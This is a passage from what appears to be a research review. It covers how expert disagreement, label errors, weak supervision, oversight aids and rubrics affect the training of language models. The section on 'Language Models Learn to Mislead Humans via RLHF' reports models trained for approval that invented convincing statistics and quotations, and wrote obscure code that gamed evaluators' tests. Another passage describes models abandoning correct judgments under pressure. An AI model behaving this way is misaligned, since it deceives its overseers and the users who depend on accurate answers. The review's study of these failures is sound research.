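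The scoring scale probably contributed, though. A two meant that the answer had no disclaimer and also overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A four meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where appropriate. An answer that recommended care but contained no disclaimer or diagnosis fits neither description, so A could defend a four and C a two. If the researchers had asked separately whether the answer included a statement that it came from an AI and whether it should have, the psychiatrists would presumably have disagreed only on the second question.

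Some of the other evidence for a coherent outlook is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues report that C gave boundaries a two 96% of the time when A gave them a four, but C gave them a two 92% of the time overall. They also say that C saw the answers as more harmful than the others did, and that this fits C's low scores for quality. But on their own scale, C's harm scores of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C saw the least harm of the three raters, while B saw the most. C did find the answers lacking in empathy and clear boundaries.

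The study had only three raters, each with a different outlook, so the researchers can't tell whether A's scores reflect a focus on safety or general generosity. B and C differ little in overall strictness, since B scored higher than C in 37% of their comparisons and lower in 31%. The researchers interviewed the raters after the scoring and used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found. Psychiatrists presumably understand their own reasoning better than Wu's participants did, but explanations given afterwards are still weak evidence of what caused a score.

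The most serious gap is that no psychiatrist scored the same answer twice. If a psychiatrist's second set of scores would correlate with the first at only 0.5, then the scores of two psychiatrists with the same outlook would also correlate at about 0.5. Without repeat scores, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from differences between psychiatrists and how much from ordinary inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Rescoring a few dozen answers some weeks later would have given a rough estimate of that inconsistency.

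Some of the disagreement may also be about facts. B's concern that a cold answer drives people away is a prediction that researchers could test by checking whether users continue the conversation or seek help. Psychiatrists might well be wrong about this even if they all agreed. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance.

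The study therefore gives good evidence of one real difference in values, over disclaimers. The disagreement also reflects unknown amounts of ambiguity, strictness and inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues present the study as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for other panels to repeat it.

Experts agree much more on some questions than on others. In trials of the DSM-5, the manual that US psychiatrists use for diagnosis, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. The MFA readers agreed fairly well about fiction, and specialists chose the question writer's answer on most GPQA questions. Poor agreement about how a chatbot should talk to someone in distress doesn't imply poor agreement about drug interactions, where a pharmacist can look up the answer.

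### Averaging experts

When experts disagree, developers often average their scores. This works well when the experts are estimating the same thing and their errors are independent. If three pharmacists put the risk of a side effect at 2%, 3% and 7%, the average of 4% may well be the best available estimate, even though none of them suggested it.

Averaging makes less sense when experts apply different standards. Suppose A and B give an answer four for boundaries and C gives it two. The average is 3.3, which is closest to the scale's description of an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive. None of the three judged the answer that way, and the description may not fit it. The median would be four, which matches A's and B's scores but leaves out C's objection.

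Preference training can also produce behaviour that none of the experts want. If half of them prefer answers with an explicit reminder that the chatbot is an AI, and the other half equally strongly prefer answers without one, both kinds of answer get the same score and training doesn't change how often the chatbot gives reminders. The reminder may then appear in some conversations and not in others for no clinical reason.

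Judging each quality separately, as Coyne proposes, doesn't always avoid the problem. In an invented example, three psychiatrists agree that an answer should open with a crisis hotline only if the user is in immediate danger and a hotline would help.

| | Is the user in immediate danger? | Would a hotline help? | Should the answer open with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
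| Second psychiatrist | Yes | No | No |
| Third psychiatrist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view contradicts the rule that all three labellers accept. A developer who combines their votes on danger and on whether a hotline would help will train the chatbot to open with the hotline, while one who asks only for an overall verdict will train it not to. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox because it can arise when several judges decide a case together.

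Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each factor before combining scores, and averaging only where agreement is adequate. Where it isn't, they recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before scoring and that it be recorded with their scores. The developer of a crisis service could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose outlook suits that service. This is harder for the developer of a general chatbot, who can't know in advance whether the next user will be casually curious about coping strategies or in acute danger. Jafari and colleagues also recommend that the chatbot respond more cautiously, or pass the conversation to a person, in the kinds of case where experts disagree most.

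## Experiments on training and supervising models with evaluators who know less

A wrong label does harm only if it changes the trained model, and a few bad labels may not change a model that already knows some pharmacology. The most direct test is to train the same model twice on the same questions, once with the wrong labels and once with corrected ones.

### Wrong labels and corrected labels

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran this test on database queries. They used BIRD, a collection of plain-English questions, each paired with a query in the database language SQL meant to answer it. One researcher proposed corrections to 600 of these pairs and a second verified them. They corrected 372 queries, or 62%. They then trained five models on the original queries and again on the corrected ones, using reinforcement learning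 that rewards a model when its answer matches the reference answer. Accuracy was 5–12% lower with the original queries.

This comes close to measuring expertise loss directly, because the two versions of each model differ only in whether someone competent had checked the reference answers. However, the original annotators may have known SQL well but been careless or misread an ambiguous question. Most of the original queries were wrong, yet the loss is modest, probably because the models had learned much of what they needed in earlier training.

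Zhu and Kang found that wrong labels harm training more than some earlier work had suggested. Shao and colleagues had reported that a maths model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, and eight were right. After a fuller check, they removed 16.4% of the data. A model trained on the remaining answers scored 8.5–10.0% lower than one trained on right answers, and no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The apparent benefit of wrong answers therefore came partly from the right answers among them and partly from practice at the required format. When a tenth of the answers were wrong, the model's score fell by only 1.5%.

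If errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, it is even possible to cancel them out on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) simulates a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. One of its two corrections replaces each reward R (1 for a pass, 0 for a rejection) with

(R − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

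A pass now earns 1.29 and a rejection −0.14. On average, a right answer earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and a wrong answer earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0, the same as with a perfect checker. In the experiments, models trained with the correction scored close to those trained with a perfect checker.

The correction assumes that the checker is equally likely to make a mistake on any question. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction on errors that depended on the question, as human errors usually do, and found no significant improvement. The correction could even make things worse. If the checker always approves the advice to take ibuprofen with warfarin, the correction raises the reward for that advice from 1 to 1.29.

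### Random and systematic errors in preference labels

Models trained on preference labels also tolerate many random errors. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's verdicts as correct, made a chosen share of them wrong, and trained a much smaller language model on these labels. They then measured how often its summaries or chat replies beat those of the model it started from (its win rate). When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, an extra ten percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons with 45% of the labels wrong, but it lost more often than it won at 50%, where the labels contained no information.

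Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: reversing labels at random, making close calls less predictable, and adding random amounts to the scores. They concluded that the rate of error matters but the kind doesn't. However, none of the three consistently favours one sort of answer, so the experiment covers carelessness and uncertainty but not systematic bias.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random labelling errors with directional ones. They used direct preference optimisation to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's labels, then tested how often it favoured the answer that Anthropic's workers had chosen. It did so 63.3% of the time with the original labels, and 62.3% when the researchers flipped labels at random at a rate of 10%. When they flipped labels at the same rate in favour of shorter answers, the figure fell to 51.7%, barely better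 than guessing.

The test probably exaggerates the difference, because its labels came from the same crowd as the training labels. Crowds tend to like long answers, so a model that has learned to prefer short ones will disagree with them on many pairs. Still, the result matches what the theory predicts, since random errors cancel out but a consistent preference for short answers doesn't. Dr. DPO, a method designed to resist wrong labels, didn't help, and it did worse than ordinary training once the length-based flips reached 20%.

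Some systematic errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that systematic shifts in labellers' ratings barely changed a reward model's scores on two standard tests. Errors are damaging when they change which answer is preferred and correlate with a feature the model can detect, such as length or a confident tone.

Even small errors of this kind can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers biases from a labeller's condition at the time, gives the example of a preference shifting from 50% to 53%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives the favoured kind of answer a lead of 0.12 points. With the penalty strength from the earlier warfarin calculation, a model that initially gave both kinds of answer equally often would end up giving the favoured kind about 77% of the time. Flipping 3% of the labels at random would leave the scores equal.

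Random errors can also favour a particular kind of answer. When Wu flipped half the labels at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The labels no longer carried any information about quality, so the reward model relied on a feature that was easy to detect. Wu then had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt. Judged by a reward model trained on the original labels, the model trained on half-flipped labels did no better than picking at random. But its own scores for the answers it picked rose steadily as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the system was working.

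It is hard to say how many real labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are. Anthropic's workers and researchers disagreed on a similar share of choices, 37%, so the estimate probably includes many differences of taste. The paper notes that disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts. Experiments that spread errors evenly across prompts are therefore likely to underestimate the damage on these ones, which may include many of the questions that need an expert.

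### Training a model to win approval

In all these experiments, the labels contained the errors before training began. Reinforcement learning adds another danger, because the model may find new answers that score well by exploiting the evaluator's weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes people worse at judging a model.

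The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set of about 34. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the choices of ordinary users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

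The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The programming evaluators were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

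| | Reading, reward model trained on similar verdicts | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved an output | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

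The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases, but people approved of them more. Approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the first reward model and by 18.3 for programming. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which understates the relative increases of about 60%. After the model was trained with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the reading questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

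Evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The trained reading model made up more convincing statistics and quotations than the original model did, and it contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied on tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

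In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. The models became more accurate and misled people far less than the models trained for approval did. This suggests that the weak reward caused the misleading behaviour.

The experiment is better evidence about hurried checking than about evaluators' lack of training. All the programming evaluators knew Python, and the paper doesn't compare them with more skilled evaluators or with people who had unlimited time. An evaluator given an afternoon might have caught most of the errors. The models are also small. A stronger model may find a correct answer more easily than a persuasive wrong one, and the same reward would then do less harm.

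### A failed replication

A later and more serious challenge is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, which reran part of the reading experiment and found two problems in the code. During training, the program cut off each story after a few hundred words, which GPT-4o estimated left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the story at all. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. In the rerun, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

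Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to the model and the Chatbot Arena reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the earlier model's accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs counts against this. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the improved model would still mislead people when it was wrong.

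The programming result holds up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

Wen and colleagues reply there that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some force, because a labeller who can't look up warfarin is in much the same position as a reward model that can't see the story. But a chatbot can have learned about warfarin even if no pharmacist labels its answers, whereas the model in this experiment couldn't read the text it was answering questions about. Neither team ran the most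 informative test, which would give the full story to the model and withhold it from the evaluator.

The reading result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the programming result is moderate evidence. Chandna and colleagues accept the underlying worry and say that products trained on users' feedback have already behaved this way. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is consistent with that claim.

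### Students that outperform their teachers

Other experiments show the opposite effect, in which a model ends up better than the labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for human labellers and a large one as a stand-in for a future AI system that knows more than they do. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains, the method has three steps. The researchers train the small model on correct labels, train the large model on the small model's labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. They then calculate

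performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher would recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions of its own. The second result is encouraging for anyone who relies on lay labellers, because the model lost only about a fifth of what expert labels would have added. But *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports particularly poor results for reward modelling, the one task that involves preference labels, and found no method that worked consistently in every setting. The published abstract warns that RLHF may scale poorly to superhuman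 models without further work.

A student model can be more accurate than its teacher partly because the two have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right only 70% of the time. This is possible if the teacher's labels show the student what the task is and fill some gaps, while the student still gets right much of what it had already learned. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the experiments support this explanation because the student's gain depends on both the teacher's accuracy and how well the two models complement each other.

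Another reason is that a student may be unable to reproduce its teacher's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* summarises theoretical work in which a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one labeller is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. A second is always wrong about drug interactions, which make up 15% of the questions, and always right about everything else, for an overall accuracy of 85%. With enough labels, a model that learns the most common verdict on each kind of question will be right almost every time if it learns from the first labeller, but only 85% of the time if it learns from the second.

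*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) sets out a formula from earlier theory that makes a similar point:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder term, which the theory requires to be small. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that fits every label exactly has no misfit, so the formula does not guarantee that it improves on the teacher. Departing from the labels doesn't guarantee improvement either, because a student that departs from them in the wrong places will have a large ε.

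The student also has to stop learning at the right time. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a mathematical analysis of image-recognition networks, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found that when data were plentiful, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long could undo some of the benefit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping as one of three standard explanations for why a student can outperform its teacher. The other two are that the student can represent more than its teacher and that its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily. The paper then examines a student with none of these advantages, so the theory is still unsettled.

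### When weak supervision fails

All of these explanations depend on the student having some reason not to copy its teacher's mistakes, but mistakes that follow a simple pattern are easy to copy. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses teachers and data with systematic biases, such as a link between the right answer and people's demographic group that holds in the training data but not in general. It finds that weak-to-strong learning can fail under these conditions, and proposes a remedy. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's learning when its questions differ from those its teacher learned on. It also notes that weakly supervised students still perform worse than those trained on correct labels, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

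A student model can probably copy laypeople's mistakes about medicine, because a language model can predict what a lay reader would believe and can tell a warm answer from a stiff one. A small model's mistakes may be more haphazard and easier to filter out. If so, experiments with small models make weak supervision look safer than it would be with people.

However, more knowledgeable labellers aren't always better teachers. In an experiment from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers tried to stop a model from exploiting flaws in how it was scored. Mixing in labels from a weaker model doubled the improvement, from 19.5 to 39.0 percentage points, while labels from a stronger model cut it from 24.9 to 2.4. The paper suggests that the weaker labels were more varied or better suited to the model being trained, but doesn't test these explanations. This side experiment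 in an unusual setting is weak evidence about pharmacists, but it adds to the case that developers should test labels by training on them as well as checking their accuracy.

### Helping non-experts to judge

A developer can also try to give labellers the knowledge they lack. Methods for doing this are part of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI work that they couldn't judge unaided. Another AI system can provide this help. When Zhu and Kang cleaned their maths data, they used GPT-5 Pro to look for valid answers that the original reference had omitted and GPT-5 to compare answers written in different forms. They checked samples by hand and revised the instructions whenever they found a mistake. They found none in the final sample of 100, which puts the true error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

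Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, and AI helpers can also be unreliable because they change their answers when pressed. Wu asked language models to choose between two chatbot answers and then pressed them to change their choice. Across 13 models, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A labeller who wrongly doubts an AI helper's warning about ibuprofen could therefore get it to withdraw the warning, then feel reassured by the helper's agreement.

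Researchers test ways of helping non-experts supervise a model with a design called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts supervise the model using the aid being tested, and the experts check the results only afterwards. If the non-experts reach the same verdicts the experts would have, the aid has prevented expertise loss.

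In 2022 Bowman and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered exam questions in academic and professional subjects, as well as questions about stories they didn't have time to read in full. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. With its help, they did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the model alone. They evidently rejected some of its wrong answers, perhaps by asking it to explain its answers. But developers hadn't trained the model to persuade them, so its mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of a model trained for approval.

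Debate addresses the risk that a model will persuade evaluators of a wrong answer by having another model argue against it. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, two copies of a language model argued for opposite answers to a question about a story. The judge couldn't read the story, but could see short quotations that a program had verified. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without arguments. When language models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite when a single model argued unopposed. Debating skill seems to help the side with the better evidence more, as long as someone argues the other side.

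Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues reported a negative result in their 2022 paper *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. All three experiments used reading questions, where a quotation can supply the information the judge lacks. A lay judge of a medical debate also lacks training, and may not understand why a quoted sentence about bleeding risk settles the question.

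Another aid is a written critique that points out possible errors before the labeller decides. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. In ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, it also found hundreds of errors that agreement figures can't reveal, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

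The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a labeller to reject a good answer. Programmers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But a lay labeller who reads a false claim that paracetamol is dangerous with warfarin has no obvious way to tell that it's false.

Wen and colleagues observe that most research on aids for evaluators, such as debate and critiques, doesn't test them on subtle, misleading errors. A good test would be to train a model for approval as Wen and colleagues did, after fixing the problems Chandna and colleagues found, and then measure whether debate or critiques restore people's ability to judge it.

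### When the model outperforms the expert

Sandwiching needs experts who know more than the model, and there may be few of them left for exam-style questions such as those in GPQA. Suppose that a model picks the better of two answers 92% of the time, a pharmacist does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer who treats the pharmacist's labels as correct will score the model at about 75%. Out of 100 comparisons, the two will disagree on about 25, and the model will be right in about 18 of these. If the developer sides with the pharmacist each time, accuracy will drop from 92% to 80%.

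The pharmacist's labels are still valuable, but more for showing which answers to check than for deciding which are correct. The 25 disagreements include 6.4 of the model's 8 mistakes, so if someone investigates each disagreement and settles it correctly, accuracy rises to 98.4%.

This calculation depends on the pharmacist making different mistakes from the model. A second model that was also right 92% of the time but repeated four-fifths of the first one's mistakes would expose only 1.6 of them. Gehrmann provides some evidence that AI judges share mistakes in this way. He asked several language models whether summaries stayed faithful to their source articles. They matched the human labels only 70–74% of the time, yet two of the most capable, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. If their disagreements with the human labels had been independent, they would have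 agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They may have shared mistakes, or both may have been right where the human labels were wrong, which would make those labels a poor gold standard.

In the same test, an older model trained on human labels for this task matched people's judgements better than any newer general-purpose model (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.50 at most). Some of this advantage may come from the older model having learned the labellers' habits, since its training and test labels came from the same collection. But the result shows that a model can still learn something from human labels that greater general ability doesn't provide.

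If a developer trains a stronger model on the pharmacist's labels, the pharmacist becomes the weak teacher. Occasional slips should do little harm, because the model can filter them out. Mistakes that the whole profession shares, such as an outdated rule that every pharmacist learned as a student, would do more harm, and hiring more pharmacists wouldn't remove them.

The developer also can't use a preference label alone to settle a disagreement between the expert and the model. If the pharmacist adds a reason that others can check, such as the relevant entry in a drug reference, the developer can find out which of them is right.

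## Tests of whether guidelines and rubrics can carry expert judgement

A pharmacist can judge only a limited number of answers, but can write a rule that guides hundreds of labellers. The rule might be to mark down any answer that recommends ibuprofen or a similar painkiller to someone on warfarin. A labeller with no medical training who follows this rule will choose answer B.

The labeller may go wrong on cases that the pharmacist didn't think of. Aspirin belongs to the same family of drugs, and cardiologists prescribe it in low doses with warfarin to some patients with artificial heart valves. A labeller who applies the rule would mark down an answer that tells such a patient to keep taking aspirin. The pharmacist could add this exception, but there are many more, and labellers won't remember fifty pages of them. The pharmacist also has to tell labellers what to do when an accurate answer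 is unkind or a friendly one is slightly wrong.

### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

Much of the guidance OpenAI published for InstructGPT's labellers is about trade-offs between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It defines each term, gives short examples of each, and explains which should come first.

OpenAI changed that order during the project. While collecting training labels, it told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks. Hiring experts would not have removed this mismatch between training and evaluation, because even an expert on warfarin could have given different labels under the two sets of instructions.

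As an exception, the final version let labellers prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Under this rule, a labeller should choose the truthful answer about warfarin, but the rule helps only those who know which answer is truthful. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested asking which answer one would rather receive from a customer assistant, and a lay labeller might well prefer the warm answer.

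All 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but clear instructions can still leave out the knowledge needed to do the task.

### One standard or each person's view

In 2022 Röttger and colleagues distinguished prescriptive guidelines, under which everyone applies one standard whatever they personally think, from descriptive guidelines, under which people give their own views. In an experiment on hate speech, people who followed a detailed prescriptive guideline agreed with each other far more than people who gave their own views.

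For the warfarin question, a prescriptive guideline suits judging the drug interaction, and a descriptive one suits judging whether patients find the wording patronising. OpenAI's instructions mixed the two kinds by giving labellers detailed rules and also asking them to consider what they would rather receive. This may be one source of the confusion about labellers' roles that Coyne criticised.

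People can also pick up unintended patterns from the examples in a guideline. In 2023 Parmar and colleagues examined 14 datasets that crowd workers had written to test language understanding. The workers often copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, and models trained on these datasets did worse on items that didn't follow those patterns. Writing items leaves more room for copying than choosing between two answers does, so the effect on preference labels may be smaller. Still, if every example of dangerous drug advice in a guideline is also curt, labellers could learn to mark down curt answers.

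Giving a guideline to a reader who lacks the experts' training is one way to test how much it conveys. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models, giving them the full guidelines for five labelling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine. Four models, all from 2024 or early 2025, matched the experts' agreed labels 64–69% of the time on average. They matched 84–87% of the labels on one legal task but only 43–47% on the other. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average slightly.

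The guidelines evidently conveyed more of what was needed for some tasks than for others. Newer models would probably do better, and the study didn't give the same guidelines to lay people or a new group of experts, so it can't show how much of the shortfall came from the guidelines and how much from the models.

### Nine experts explain their criteria

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the criteria an expert can put into words help a model predict that expert's judgements. Nine experts, three from language research and six from the IT industry, scored machine-written business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers later asked them about their professional background, the criteria they used for each quality, and their reasons for particular scores.

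Lin and colleagues then tried to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 give the same scores as each expert. They used AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes inside a model while leaving most of its knowledge alone. One version used only the expert's background, another added the stated criteria, and a third also added the reasons. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

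| Expert | Accuracy with background only | Change after adding criteria | Change after adding criteria and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | +2.0 points | +1.6 points |
| B | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 20.3% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |

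Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, and the average change was −3.2 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they couldn't fully put into words. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy rose for all nine experts when the researchers left the model unedited and put a few of each expert's scored proposals in the prompt.

But most of the losses are small. The percentages fit test sets of roughly 40 to 150 scores per expert. If those were the real sizes, experts C and F lost one prediction each, B and E lost two each, and G lost the most, with eight. Even if the criteria made no difference, at least seven of the eight changes would go in the same direction about 7% of the time.

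The editing method is another possible cause, because developers mostly use it to change a model's stored facts, and a rule for scoring innovativeness is not that sort of fact. A model this small may also be bad at applying such rules. The researchers did not report the more obvious test of putting the criteria in a stronger model's prompt.

Lin and colleagues raise a third possibility. They collected the criteria after the scoring, so the experts may have described standards they worked out later. When they asked the experts to repeat some scores about three months later, only 37.5% were the same, although none differed by more than one point. They don't report how many scores were repeated, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight.

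They also found that the edited model predicted some qualities much better than others, averaging 36% accuracy for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. They attribute the gap to how much of the evidence for each quality is in the proposal itself. That explanation doesn't fit market size well, because the model reached 34% accuracy on it even though the researchers say elsewhere that it often requires outside knowledge. The experiment is only weak evidence for tacit knowledge, but it shows that experts' descriptions of their own standards can make a model worse at imitating those experts, so a developer should test such descriptions before relying on them.

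### How a rubric works

A rubric usually covers a single question, so its author doesn't need to foresee every drug or every patient. In an invented example, a pharmacist writes six criteria for the warfarin question and gives each one points.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A meets it | Answer B meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +8 | No | Yes |
| Explains the risk of serious bleeding | +4 | No | No |
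| Suggests paracetamol instead | +3 | No | Yes |
| Warns that regular paracetamol can affect warfarin | +3 | No | Yes |
| Is warm and well organised | +2 | Yes | No |
| Describes ibuprofen as fine with food | −9 | Yes | No |

A grader, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = points for all the criteria met / total positive points available

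Answer A gets (2 − 9) / 20, or −35%, and answer B gets 14 / 20, or 70%. The grader doesn't need to know about warfarin because the pharmacist has put the relevant knowledge into the criteria. The points also record how much each fault matters, which a preference label doesn't.

Rubrics carry expert judgement best when their criteria are specific. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) recommends writing that an answer "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" rather than that it mentions the creatinine value. Anyone can check the first version against the text. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier research on assessment which found that vague criteria lead raters to interpret a rubric differently or fall back on their overall impression. Labellers who rely on an overall impression may again reward a confident tone.

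The points in a rubric are harder to justify than the criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark based on clinical guidelines, criticises rubrics like OpenAI's because people set the weights by hand without explaining why one item counts for more than another. Weights can also have less effect than intended. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, an answer gains 6 points for meeting one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, while a formatting failure loses only 1. The paper claims that this prevents a dangerous but well-formatted answer from scoring well. But raw scores run from −58 to 92, so on these weights alone an answer that failed only the safety criterion would still score 93%, and 80% is enough to count as correct. A dangerous answer would probably fail other criteria too, but the points don't guarantee a low score.

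### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests medical chatbots with rubrics that physicians wrote. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most of these criteria are each specific to one conversation. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria that apply to many conversations, on matters such as when to send someone to an emergency department. Groups of physicians checked that these suited the conversations in which OpenAI used them.

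OpenAI then had physicians grade chatbot answers against the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. In nearly all cases, two physicians had independently decided whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Since the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.36.

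This is modest agreement for such narrow questions, but differences in the physicians' strictness explain little of the disagreement. The physician doing the grading accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, compared with 15.8% for the criterion being graded. The psychiatrists who scored answers from one to five differed much more in how they used the scale. Yes-or-no criteria may leave less room for one expert to be stricter than another, although the two studies also differed in subject and in how they chose their experts.

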